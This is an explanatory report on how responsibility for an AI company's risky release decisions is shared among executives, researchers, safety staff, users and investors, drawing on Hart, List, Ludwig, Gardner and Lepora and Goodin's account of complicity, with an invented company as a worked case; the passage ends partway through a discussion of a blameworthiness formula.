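# Who shares responsibility for an AI company's risky decisions: leaders, employees, users and investors

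## The people behind an AI company's decisions and the senses of responsibility

Some companies build AI systems that their own leaders, or informed critics, think may cause catastrophic harm. In this report, a "risky decision" is a choice by those leaders to develop or release such a system. The leaders depend on researchers to train the system, customers to pay to use it, and investors to cover the costs that customers do not. If the decision is wrong, how much responsibility do these other people share, and what should they do about it?

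Versions of this question became prominent for scientists and engineers with the creation and use of the first atomic bomb, as Deborah Johnson notes in *Responsibility*, an encyclopedia entry on the English-language debate. Any answer depends on what each person contributes, knows and can stop. It also depends on what "responsible" means, because the word has several senses that people easily confuse.

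### Who takes part

Executives decide what to build and when to release it. A board of directors usually appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Both executives and directors can see the internal test results and stop a release.

How they divide that power varies. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described its arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so ordinary shareholders could not outvote them even if they all voted together. Employees have votes on a few limited matters. Another class of shares, held mainly by business partners, carries no votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing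 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Staff therefore have some formal power over who governs the company, but they can use it only together with the founders.

Researchers who build the models supply a scarce skill. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist writing in early 2025 passed on one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The guess is second-hand and the number was already growing, so it is better evidence of scarcity than of an exact count. Standout researchers earned $5 million or more a year. Researchers also shape a model through ordinary work, such as choosing which features to build first and how to test them. They can do more by acting together. When one AI company's board dismissed its chief executive, staff secured the chief executive's return by threatening to leave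 en masse. But the venture capitalist conceded that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, since the leaders control the budget and others replace those who resign.

Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities and work on ways to keep the models under control. They may know more about the risk than anyone else at the company. But their power is mostly advisory, and the company's leaders can go ahead despite their warnings unless the company has given them a veto.

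Users are the largest group outside the company. OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers by December 2026, or roughly one subscriber for every twelve weekly users, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. All users add to a product's reach, and paying users also add income. They see the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish, normally after the leaders have approved the release. Any user can leave, but the company would not notice the loss of one.

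Business customers are fewer, and each spends much more. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated in June that they supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that nearly 2,000 customers pay the company $1 million or more a year, and that the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment, so a very large customer on those terms could remove a noticeable part of the company's income at short notice.

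Venture investors fund a company while it is small and its prospects are doubtful, in return for shares and sometimes a board seat. Large corporate backers come later and often supply more than money. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia. It also announced a partnership with Amazon and a supply of Nvidia computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, supply its computing and compete with it. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their online marketplaces. Such backers have leverage even without voting shares, because they can withhold computing or access to customers. Withholding new money might have less effect. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and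 still had $131 billion on hand, although it had promised far more than that to its computing suppliers.

People who save through index funds are the furthest from an AI company's decisions. An index fund buys the shares of every company on a published list, and many people hold such funds through their pensions without looking at the list. *Index Funds Are Being Forced to Buy SpaceX* (Ehsan, 2026) describes how an index formula made millions of savers larger shareholders in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, without giving them a say. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100, a list of large companies, on December 21, 2026. The bank JPMorgan expects demand for more than $12 billion of Anthropic's shares from funds that track the list, according to *AI: Feeding the Geese Again* (Parekh, 2026).

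People who buy Anthropic shares directly can at least read its prospectus, but readers disagree about how plainly it describes the danger. Fried wrote that the company wants every investor to know its product poses existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

### The drunken captain

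In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story, which Johnson reprints in full, to distinguish four senses of "responsible". A sea captain is responsible for the safety of everyone on board. He drinks every night of the voyage and loses the ship, but survives. Some people say he was insane, but the doctors find him responsible for his actions. He insists that the winter storms were responsible. The courts convict him of negligence and hold him liable for the losses, and he is morally responsible for many deaths.

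Role responsibility means the duties a person has because of their position. The captain had these duties before he started drinking. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) apply Hart's senses to AI systems and divide role responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. They add that an organisation should assign tasks clearly, that the person must be able to carry them out, and that the tasks should not conflict with the person's other duties. For instance, an engineer should not have to deliver a product on time if that conflicts with the duty to make it acceptably safe.

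People and things are causally responsible for an event if they helped bring it about. Storms can be causally responsible for damage, and being a cause does not by itself make a person blameworthy. A driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack causes the crash but may be blameless. Most events have many causes, so Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Suppose seven directors all vote for a release that needed only four votes. No single vote made the difference, but each belongs to a group of four that was just enough to carry the motion and would have fallen short without it. By this test, all seven directors are causes of the release.

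Liability responsibility concerns who must pay, make amends or accept punishment. It often follows fault, but under strict liability a company may have to pay for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Hart's captain is liable morally as well as legally. Porter and colleagues treat moral responsibility as a separate sense, and they distinguish being the author of an outcome from being open to blame for it. They also hold that nobody is morally responsible or legally liable for an outcome without being one of its causes. This requirement matters a great deal for subscribers and small investors, whose causal contribution is tiny or doubtful, and theories of complicity (responsibility for one's connection to a wrong that someone else commits) disagree about it.

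Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand and control what one is doing. The doctors found that the captain had this ability, and so does almost any adult who works for, pays or funds an AI company. Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems cannot bear moral or legal responsibility because they cannot choose to act differently. If they are right, a company cannot pass the blame to its model.

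The legal philosopher John Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argued that Hart's list leans too far towards blame and punishment. He thought something more basic lies beneath it, the ability to answer for oneself when someone asks "why did you do that?" A person can answer with a justification, which gives good enough reasons for the act, or with an excuse, which admits that the act was not justified but gives good reasons for the fear, anger or confusion behind it. Gardner's view is attractive partly because the question makes sense before anything has gone wrong. Anyone can ask a researcher or an investor why they take part, and they may have a good answer.

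### When a person is to blame

Lima and Cha (2020), in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, list five conditions that philosophers commonly require for blame:

- Agency: the person can make moral choices.
- Causal link: what they did, or failed to do, helped to bring about the outcome.
- Knowledge: they knew, or could have known, what might follow.
- Freedom: nobody forced them.
- Wrongdoing: the act or omission was wrong.

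Lima and Cha see little difficulty in showing that AI developers have agency and freedom. They find it harder to establish causation and knowledge. A system that learns for itself may do things that nobody designed, and some scholars ask whether this breaks the causal link between the developers' actions and the harm. The developers may also be unable to predict what the system will do. In a chapter on responsibility and control, van de Poel and Sand point out that the risks of new technologies, including AI, may be impossible to know before they occur. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for leaders who have already estimated the probability of a catastrophe, because they know they are risking one even if they don't know it will happen.

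Ignorance excuses less than people tend to suppose. According to *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?*, it is plausible to excuse someone who did not know, and could not have known, that an act would turn out badly. The essay gives the examples of an energy company's chief executive who does not realise how much carbon dioxide a strategy will produce, and a climate sceptic who picks a polluting supplier over a clean one at a similar price. Both lack a belief they would need to see the harm, so the question is whether they could have acquired it. Ignorance is culpable when a person ought to have found out what they did not know. Johnson describes a bank's night guard who forgets to check a door and lets in a burglar. The guard did not know the door was open, but is to blame because checking it was the guard's job. What a person ought to find out therefore depends partly on their role.

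Responsibility is harder to assign when a program is large. It may run to millions of lines of code, and no one can understand all of it. Engineers rely on each other's work without being able to inspect it. Porter and colleagues use the standard term "problem of many hands" for situations where so many people influence a system that it is very hard to trace responsibility accurately or fairly to any one of them.

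Philosophers distinguish backward-looking responsibility, which is blame for what someone has done, from forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to prevent or repair harm whether or not one is to blame for it. For example, a passenger who finds the captain drunk and could wake the first officer has a duty to do so, even though the passenger has done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) draws the same distinction for groups. Whether a company can itself be to blame, apart from its members, is a separate dispute.

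A risky decision raises both kinds of question, because someone must answer for having approved it and someone may still be able to prevent the harm it could cause. These may be different people. A founder who has left the company may have much to answer for but no power to change anything, while a newly hired engineer may be able to prevent harm from a decision they had no part in.

### An invented company

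Suppose a publicly traded company has 3,000 staff and 40 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Subscriptions bring in $800 million a month, or $2.4 billion a quarter. For comparison, The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI told investors its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

An AI company's leaders have a new model ready. They think there is a 2% chance that it will cause a catastrophe that kills very many people. They also expect the model to bring large benefits, and they approve its release. Six people are involved in this case.

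| Person | What they supply | What they know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The final decision, with the board's agreement | All the test results and the 2% estimate | Delay or cancel the release |
| Researcher who trains models | Part of the training method, as one of 150 people on the team | The 2% estimate, from an internal report | Object, refuse the work or resign |
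| Safety researcher | Tests for dangerous behaviour, and some of the safeguards | The evidence behind the estimate, having helped to write the report | Warn the leaders, speak out or resign |
| Subscriber | $240 a year | News reports that the company's leaders worry about catastrophe, but no figure | Cancel in any month |
| Early investor | $10 million in the company's first year, in return for shares they still hold | That the founders always thought advanced AI dangerous, but no figure | Sell the shares or press the leaders in private, without a seat on the board |
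| Index-fund saver | $500 of the company's shares, inside a $50,000 pension fund | Nothing about the model, or that the fund holds the company | Move to another fund; the fund's manager casts the votes |

The invented company put its model on sale a month ago, and so far nothing has gone wrong. Neither researcher can cancel the release. Two rival companies expect to finish comparable models within a year.

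## The view that leaders, or the company itself, are responsible

The leaders of the invented company released a model that they thought had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the release was wrong, which is disputable, it seems natural to blame only the people who made the decision. Individualists defend roughly this answer by arguing that only persons can be to blame, each for their own choices. Other philosophers think the company itself can be to blame, whether or not anyone in it is. On both views, most of the people who take part are not responsible for the release.

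### Blame for one's own choices

In *Collective Responsibility* (1948), H. D. Lewis considered it an especially certain ethical principle that nobody can be responsible for what another person does. He was writing soon after the Second World War, when philosophers were debating whether the German people as a whole were guilty of Nazi crimes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous".

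Later individualists argued that groups cannot be to blame. R. S. Downie argued that blame requires a morally faulty decision, and that groups do not make moral choices. Jan Narveson held that only an individual can literally bear full responsibility. Marion Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, accepts part of this case. A company can adopt policies and cause harm, but it does not seem to be conscious, and Smiley thinks intending something requires consciousness. Smiley adds that people who seem to blame a group may instead be blaming the members who represent it, or all of its members.

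Stephen Sverdlik, another individualist, argued that it is unfair to blame someone for a result they did not intend. Read strictly, this would excuse almost everyone who takes a reckless risk, including Hart's drunken captain, who did not intend to lose the ship. It would also excuse an AI company's leaders, who do not intend a catastrophe. Individualists therefore need to count recklessness as a fault, which they can easily do because running a known risk is a choice.

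Everyone else still answers for their own faults. A researcher who hides a bad test result is to blame for hiding it, even if someone else chose to release the model. Researchers may also be negligent. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, an article on developers' responsibility for neural networks, describes a common argument that developers control a network's design and training, so they are to blame for foreseeable harm they failed to guard against. The article points out that this argument is much weaker if nobody could foresee what the network would do. In the invented company, however, both researchers knew of the 2% estimate.

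Narveson thought responsibility also depends on how freely people belong to a group. In his view, they bear the most responsibility when they can choose both to join and to leave, and the least when they can choose neither. Both researchers chose their jobs and can resign, although they would lose far more by resigning than the subscriber would by cancelling. The index-fund saver may have joined a pension scheme automatically, but can switch to another fund. That option makes "I had no way out" a poor excuse, but it does not make the saver guilty of the chief executive's choice.

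Individualism suits AI companies in that a few identifiable people approve each release after seeing the test results, and blaming them stops them from hiding behind the company's name. It works less well when many small faults cause a disaster. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, retells a case that the philosopher Philip Pettit had used earlier. In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the operating company was extremely sloppy about safety, from top to bottom, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm.

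List calls such a shortfall a "responsibility gap". He warns that a gap does not show that the company is to blame, because there may be terrible events for which nobody bears much blame. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre, where people get hurt although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved reasonably. Nobody is to blame, and the crowd is too loose a collection of people to bear blame itself. Anyone who blames the ferry company therefore has to show that a company is different from a crowd.

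### How a company could be to blame

Peter French argued that the difference lies in how companies make decisions. They have procedures for choosing actions on rational grounds, standards of conduct stricter than those of the wider community, and defined roles that give people particular powers. At an AI company, these might include a release policy, the board's voting rules and the chief executive's authority to delay a launch. The company can keep the same procedures even if everyone in it is replaced.

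List sets three conditions for responsibility. An agent must be able to judge right and wrong and act on those judgments, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and control its choice. He thinks a well-organised company can meet all three. The invented company had a report on the danger and could have delayed the release. Whether it could make moral judgments depends on how its leaders set it up. If its procedures gave moral objections no way to affect a launch, it would fail the first condition, and the people who designed those procedures would bear some responsibility.

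Critics reply that talk of what a company believes or wants is only a metaphor for what its members believe or want. List answers that economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit based on beliefs about their market. If the best explanations need to refer to a firm's goals and beliefs, he thinks there is good reason, at least provisionally, to accept those goals and beliefs as real. This would make companies agents only in a weak sense, since List's basic definition of an agent is broad enough to cover a thermostat. The argument for blaming companies therefore has to rest mostly on their ability to make moral judgments and control what they do.

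Control is the harder of these to explain. In a book on group agency, List and Pettit argued that a group's control is no more mysterious than a person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves open what a group's control consists of and whether any group has it. Other philosophers have since suggested that a group has control if it responds to reasons. On this view, we can test an AI company's control by asking whether it would have cancelled the release if the report had put the risk at 20% instead of 2%. If it would have gone ahead whatever the report contained, it had the information but did not respond to it.

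Smiley thinks critics of blaming groups are right if such blame requires a group to have intentions. But that requirement belongs to one notion of blame, which Smiley traces to Immanuel Kant. People could instead ask whether a group produces bad things and whether it makes sense to blame it for them. This avoids the question of whether a company can have intentions. It also makes blaming a company a less serious charge than blaming a person, because the charge no longer implies a guilty will.

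### Three directors and a release

List's best argument that a company's judgments can differ from its members' judgments is based on voting. His example is a court with three judges, but a company's board can have the same problem.

Suppose three directors, Ada, Ben and Cora, must decide whether to release a model. They agree that the company should release it only if the safety tests are sound and the safeguards are sufficient. They answer as follows.

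| Director | Are the tests sound? | Are the safeguards sufficient? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the release itself, it loses by two votes to one. But if the board's rule is to vote on each question and then draw the conclusion that follows, the tests and the safeguards each pass by two votes to one. The company therefore releases the model, although only Ada thinks it should.

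The court in List's example must answer three questions instead of two. Each judge answers no to a different question, so a majority answers yes to each one, even though every judge rejects the conclusion that those answers support. A board that also had to answer a third question, such as whether the model's benefits are large enough, could likewise release a model that every director opposed.

If the board voted on the release itself, Ben and Cora would block it. The board's own record would still show one majority satisfied with the tests and another satisfied with the safeguards, so the board could not explain its decision consistently. More generally, List reports that a group that wants consistent judgments on several connected questions must sometimes overrule the majority on at least one of them. The company's judgment therefore depends on its procedure as well as on its members'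 opinions.

Now suppose the tests were unsound, the safeguards were inadequate, and the model causes a catastrophe. Suppose too that Ada was reasonably mistaken about both, Ben about the tests, and Cora about the safeguards. Ada can say that she made an honest error, and the other two can say that they never thought the company should release the model. If only people can be to blame, it seems that nobody is. But Ben had spotted the problem with the safeguards and Cora the problem with the tests, so the board had everything it needed to refuse the release. That is why it seems right to blame the company even if no director is at fault.

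All three directors caused the release. Each question passed by a single vote, so if Ben had rejected the tests or Cora had rejected the safeguards, the company would not have gone ahead. Any gap in responsibility must therefore be about fault. Individualists can reasonably reply that Ben and Cora could see the two votes were leading to a release and could have objected, and that the board could have chosen a better rule.

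The gap is harder to close when nobody sees all the answers. One committee might certify the tests and another the safeguards, with the release going ahead automatically once both have signed. Each committee may do its job reasonably without learning what the other committee's dissenters knew. Individualists can still ask whether the people who designed the process should have seen the danger. If the design was reasonable too, individualists have to accept that nobody is to blame.

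### Feinberg's four arrangements

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four ways in which a group can be liable for harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* lists them, and each could arise at an AI company:

- Liability without fault: the group must answer for the harm even though some or all of its members did nothing wrong. A court might fine the invented company for a defect that nobody could have found. If the fine cut its share price by a tenth, the index-fund saver would lose $50.
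- Liability with contributory and noncontributory fault: the members share a fault, but only some of them cause harm by it. Every team might skip a required test when only one team's model has a dangerous flaw.
- Liability with the contributory fault of every member: all the members are at fault, and all of them help to cause the harm. The directors might unanimously approve a release that they know to be reckless.
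- Liability with collective, nondistributive fault: the group is at fault in a way that does not divide into faults of its members. The three directors are an example if their mistakes and their voting rule were all reasonable.

In the case of the skipped tests, whether anyone is harmed can depend on luck. A company may release several dangerous models before one of them causes a disaster, or may never cause one. A team that skipped its test was careless whether or not a disaster followed, and Feinberg thought that people who share a fault deserve no credit if their own lapse happens to do no harm.

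Feinberg thought that blame varies within a faulty group, depending on how much initiative a person took, how important their task was and how much authority they had. These factors have no common scale, so he judged case by case. He also separated liability from guilt. Hannah Arendt, replying to Feinberg, agreed that a person can be liable for things they have not done, but that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt". So the index-fund saver can fairly lose $50 without having done anything wrong.

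### Many hands

The problem of many hands makes responsibility for large AI systems hard to trace. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, described the problem in a 1980 article about public officials. According to *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, people who act as one of many also tend to play down the ethical side of their own actions.

The case of the three directors is different from a case of many hands. When many hands are involved, there may be plenty of individual fault that outsiders cannot trace, and better records could help them find it. Records would not help with the three directors, because their votes and reasons are already known. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gaps people attribute to AI always reduce to one of two older problems, either many hands or whether a collective agent can be responsible. If so, how the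 makers of AI organise their work matters more than the novelty of the technology.

Tricia Griffin's research tests how well the many-hands excuse fits AI developers. For a doctoral thesis, Griffin interviewed 40 developers and examined official AI ethics guidelines, according to Maastricht University's *PhD Defence Tricia Ann Griffin*. Griffin asked 37 of the developers whether they could pause a project, or withdraw part of a live system, to investigate a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, thirteen said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they had no such authority. Developers also thought they had much less authority once a system was in use.

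These answers suggest that many developers are not powerless, but they are weak evidence about today's leading AI companies. Griffin interviewed people from many industries in 2022, recruiting them mostly through LinkedIn. Those who agreed to talk may care more about ethics than their colleagues do. Pausing one's own project also takes much less power than stopping the release of a company's main model, which neither researcher in the invented company can do.

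Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, then compared existing studies of developers with the excuses that Thompson and another scholar, Helen Nissenbaum, associate with many hands. The article is a philosophical analysis of earlier research and not a new survey. Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* summarises it as drawing on 12 empirical studies and answering four excuses:

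| Excuse | Reply |
|---|---|
| They did not intend the misuse of their system | If they foresaw it, they should at least have designed against it |
| They could not know how others would use the system | They choose and refine the data, so they are well placed to anticipate misuse |
| Their employer made them do it | The pressure is real, but they often have discretion over technical choices |
| The harm was inevitable | Expecting a harm is a reason to reduce it |

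The replies are strongest against developers who say they have no choices to explain. They give less reason to think that a developer shares the blame for a release. A developer can choose a model's settings without having a say in whether the company sells it, and one who designed against every misuse they foresaw might still work for leaders who take reckless risks.

Griffin and colleagues also found that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role. But they lack a strong community that could examine their choices, and their workplaces often make it hard to act on their judgment. Some of the excuses may therefore describe real obstacles, many of which a company's leaders could remove.

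In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Griffin agrees that legal responsibility should lie with the companies that deploy AI or with their chief executives, but thinks developers should still account for their choices. In the Dutch child benefit scandal, for example, someone programmed an algorithm so that it treated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud, yet the public discussion never included the developers. Asking developers to explain their choices is close to what Gardner meant by responsibility, and it need not lead to blame.

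### Whether blaming a company is idle

Kirk Ludwig doubts that blaming a company achieves anything unless the blame requires at least one member to act differently. In *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019), he points out that a group changes its behaviour only if its members change theirs.

Ludwig therefore proposes that it should always be possible to break down a group's responsibility into its members' responsibilities, with none left over. He treats group action the same way. "The Supreme Court ruled" means that each justice contributed to the ruling through their role, and that no separate agent called the Court did anything. Likewise, "the company released the model" would describe what many people did, some very indirectly.

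Ludwig thinks that when a group intentionally causes harm together, each member is fully responsible, however many there are. He imagines a gang of ten who beat a man to death, each landing an equal number of equally powerful blows. If they divided the responsibility, each would answer for only a tenth of a death, and each member of a gang of a million would hardly be to blame at all. Ludwig extends his conclusion to harms that a group foresees without intending them.

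If Ludwig's reasoning applied to the invented company, each of the 150 researchers on the training team could be as responsible as one who had built the model alone. Lewis and Narveson would judge them far less harshly. But unlike the gang, which shares a plan to kill, the researchers share a plan to build a useful product, and Christopher Kutz and other theorists of joint projects disagree with individualists about how much a shared plan matters. Ludwig also sets aside authority, hierarchy and delegation for lack of space. Those distinguish a researcher from a chief executive, so his argument does not yet settle what either is responsible for.

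Defenders of company responsibility can accept that a company acts through individuals. French warned that members of a blameworthy group are not automatically blameless, and List accepts that some may bear responsibility for the parts they played, depending on the case. They deny only that individuals' shares of responsibility must always add up to the whole. List compares a company to a person, whose muscles and brain contribute to an action without being the agent who performs it. The comparison is imperfect because a researcher, unlike a muscle, can refuse to take part.

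Their more practical answer is that a court can fine a company or restrict what it may do, which gives its managers a reason to change its procedures even if nobody can prove that any of them was at fault. Ludwig could reply that the penalty works only because it gives individuals reasons to act. That seems right, but it does not show that the company was blameless. In the case of the three directors, Ludwig must either find at least one of them at fault or conclude that nobody and nothing was responsible.

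Penalties are much less useful for a catastrophe that kills very many people, because afterwards the company might be unable to pay, or there might be no court left to fine it. List suggests an earlier check. Before a powerful organisation may operate where the stakes are high, it would have to show that its procedures make it capable of bearing responsibility. A ferry company that could not show this would not have been allowed to run ferries. For an AI company, the law might require the board itself to see every serious objection and then vote on the release. Individualists could welcome such a rule too, because it would ensure that some identifiable people made the decision knowingly.

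### The six people

List names three roles that can make a person partly responsible for what a company does, provided they play them knowingly and voluntarily. Managers and representatives carry out the company's decisions. Directors, owners and regulators authorise them. Founders and others who design the organisation shape how it decides. Shareholders count as owners, but List doesn't include customers in any of the three roles.

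Applied to the invented company, and assuming that the release was wrong, the two views give these verdicts.

| Person | If only persons can be to blame | If the company can be to blame too |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | To blame for approving the release | To blame for carrying out the company's decision, alongside the company |
| Researcher who trains models | Answers only for their own faults, such as careless work | Contributed to the company's action, but did not decide or authorise it |
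| Safety researcher | Answers only for their own faults, such as toning down the report | The same, unless the company's rules had required their approval |
| Subscriber | Not to blame for the release | Not to blame, being outside the company |
| Early investor | Not to blame for the release, but perhaps for backing the founders carelessly | Perhaps slightly to blame, as an owner who knew the founders thought AI dangerous |
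| Index-fund saver | Not to blame | Not to blame, but loses money if a court fines the company |

Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* gives the verdict on the subscriber some practical support. It argues that holding users morally responsible for limiting their use of AI is often unjustified and distracts from political change, and compares this with campaigns for responsible consumerism, which drew attention away from climate policy. Concentrating blame on the company and its leaders keeps attention on the people with the most power to change things.

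The verdict on the researcher who trains models is harder to accept. The researcher read the 2% estimate and kept working, and without the training team the leaders would have had nothing to release. An individualist could say that continuing was itself a fault. But the work may have been careful and honest, and it seems wrong because it helped other people do something wrong. Lewis's principle that nobody answers for another person's conduct does not explain when giving such help is a fault.

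## Complicity as contributing to another's wrong

Doing careful, honest work for people who then do something wrong may itself be wrong because the work helped them do it. On the causal account of complicity, people share responsibility for someone else's wrong if they knowingly help to bring it about. The person who commits the wrong is the principal, and a person who bears responsibility for helping is an accomplice. If the release was wrong, the principals at the invented company are the chief executive and the directors who approved it.

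### Gardner's puzzle

The Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn wrote that a courageous man refuses to take part in the lie. The lie may come into the world and even rule it, but "not through me". Solzhenitsyn seems to divide morality into making a difference, for instance by preventing wrongs, and not taking part in wrongs that will happen anyway. In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) found it puzzling how a wrong could come into the world through someone who made no difference to it.

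Gardner argues that no one can be complicit in a wrong without making a difference to it. Principals and accomplices both make a difference, but accomplices do so through principals, whom they help, pay or encourage to commit the wrong. Gardner leaves aside people who only profit from a wrong or help to hide it afterwards. They may be acting badly too, but they did not help to bring the wrong about.

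If accomplices are also causes, it is less obvious why they are not principals, and why we should not say that the researcher released the model. Gardner replies that there are many things a person cannot do through someone else. A man who pays a hitman causes a death, but only the hitman kills. Likewise, a parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in without food kills the child, while a parent who fails to stop someone else from poisoning the child does not, but may be complicit in the killing. Releasing a model also seems to be something a person cannot do through someone else, since only people with the authority to release it can do so and everyone else can only help.

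This lets Gardner keep much of what attracted Lewis to individualism. People answer only for their own actions, but those actions include contributing to what others do. The chief executive has to justify the release, and the researcher has to justify helping with it.

An accomplice is not necessarily less to blame. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, thinks Gardner's distinction is mainly about wording. Someone who pays another person to lie has not lied, but has done something morally equivalent. Bazargan-Forward compares two murders. In one, I ask a friend to kill my enemy and think there is a 60% chance that the friend will do it. In the other, I build a killing machine that works 60% of the time. If my enemy dies in both cases, I seem to be liable on the same basis, even though my friend freely chose to kill.

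Blomberg similarly compares killing through another person to killing with a gun, but notes that the other person, unlike the gun, is presumably fully to blame as well. If so, blaming the chief executive need not reduce the researcher's blame. These examples show that acting through someone else is no defence in itself. But they involve people who want someone dead, so they do not show that the researcher, who wants nobody to come to harm, is as much to blame as the chief executive.

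Gardner also holds that failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice. He thinks it does so less often than actively helping, because people can usually control their own conduct better than other people's. Whether staying silent at work makes someone an accomplice depends partly on their role.

### Ways of being involved

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher, developed a much more detailed causal account. According to Hugo Slim's 2013 review of their book, the account began when a young soldier in a war-torn country asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and afterwards wondered whether her answer was a form of complicity.

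Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that there are many ways of being involved in another person's wrong, some worse than others. The table below gives their main categories, with examples from the invented company.

| Kind of involvement | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint wrongdoing | Committing the wrong together with others | Directors vote together for a release they know to be reckless |
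| Collaborating | Going along with a plan that the wrongdoer made | A manager reluctantly carries out the launch plan |
| Contributing in some other way | Knowingly doing something that may help | A supplier provides computing for the launch |
| Conniving | Tacitly letting the wrong happen | A team leader notices a skipped test and looks away |
| Condoning | Forgiving the wrong | Staff forgive the leaders for an earlier reckless release |

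In *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017), Lepora and Goodin explain that joint wrongdoing is more than complicity because everyone who takes part is a principal and bears full responsibility, as Ludwig also concluded about the gang of ten. Conniving and condoning are often less than complicity because they may have no effect, but they become complicity when they contribute to a wrong. If staff forgive one reckless release, for example, the leaders may feel freer to approve the next.

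Joint wrongdoing and contributing can be hard to distinguish in technical work. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, counts a researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm as a contributor to later harm, though possibly a blameless one. But consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are joint wrongdoers, because their work is part of the wrong.

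If we describe the wrong as releasing a dangerous model, the researcher who trains models only contributed to it, but if we describe it as building and releasing one, the researcher carried out part of it. The first description fits the invented case better, because a model kept inside the company for safety testing would not have exposed the public to the same risk.

### How complicity varies in degree

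Some contributions are more central than others. The blogger georgia15 quotes the definition in reading notes on the book. Each way the wrong might come about has a probability, and a contribution's centrality is the share of the total probability that belongs to the ways in which the contribution is necessary.

Suppose there was a 90% chance that the company would train its own model and a 10% chance that it would release one licensed from a rival. The training team's work is necessary only in the first case, so its centrality is 0.9. A single researcher's centrality is much lower, because the team would usually have trained the model without them.

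Lepora and Goodin measure a contribution's centrality in advance, because they think morality should guide people when they have to act. This makes their account suitable for risky decisions, since the researcher's contribution to the release is equally central whether or not a catastrophe follows.

Proximity is how close a contribution is to the wrong in the chain of causes. A person is less responsible if many choices and chance events lie between their act and the wrong. Employees who train a model act before the safety tests and the board's decision, either of which could have stopped the release. An employee who makes the model available after the board has approved it is much closer to the wrong, although the job may take little skill.

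Contributions also differ in how easily people can undo them. A subscriber can cancel next month, but an engineer who published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) could never take them back. Timing also matters because an act that comes after one wrong can still help to sustain a continuing practice. A subscription that starts after the launch cannot have caused it, but may help to keep the model on sale.

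Another difference is between people who make a plan and people who follow it. Lepora and Goodin imagine two scientists working on a nuclear bomb. One helps plan the project, while the other does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for pay. Both are complicit in producing the bomb, but their roles differ greatly. Some people who follow a plan adopt it as their own and adjust their work to make it succeed, while others do only what it requires.

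A person's state of mind matters most in deciding whether they are complicit at all. Accomplices must act voluntarily, and they must know, or be at fault for not knowing, that they may be contributing to something and that it is wrong. They don't have to want the wrong to happen, though Lepora and Goodin think it is worse if they do.

### The formula

Lepora and Goodin combine these considerations in a formula. In the words that georgia15 quotes, the blameworthiness of a complicit act is a function of four factors: the badness of the principal's wrong, the helper's responsibility for the contributory act, the extent of the contribution and the extent of shared purpose. Reagle writes it in symbols:

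Blameworthiness = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

RF is the responsibility factor, which covers how voluntarily and knowingly the person acted. BF is how bad the wrong is, CF is the contribution and SP is the shared purpose. If someone is not responsible for their act at all, RF is zero and so is the result. For example, a bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame for it.

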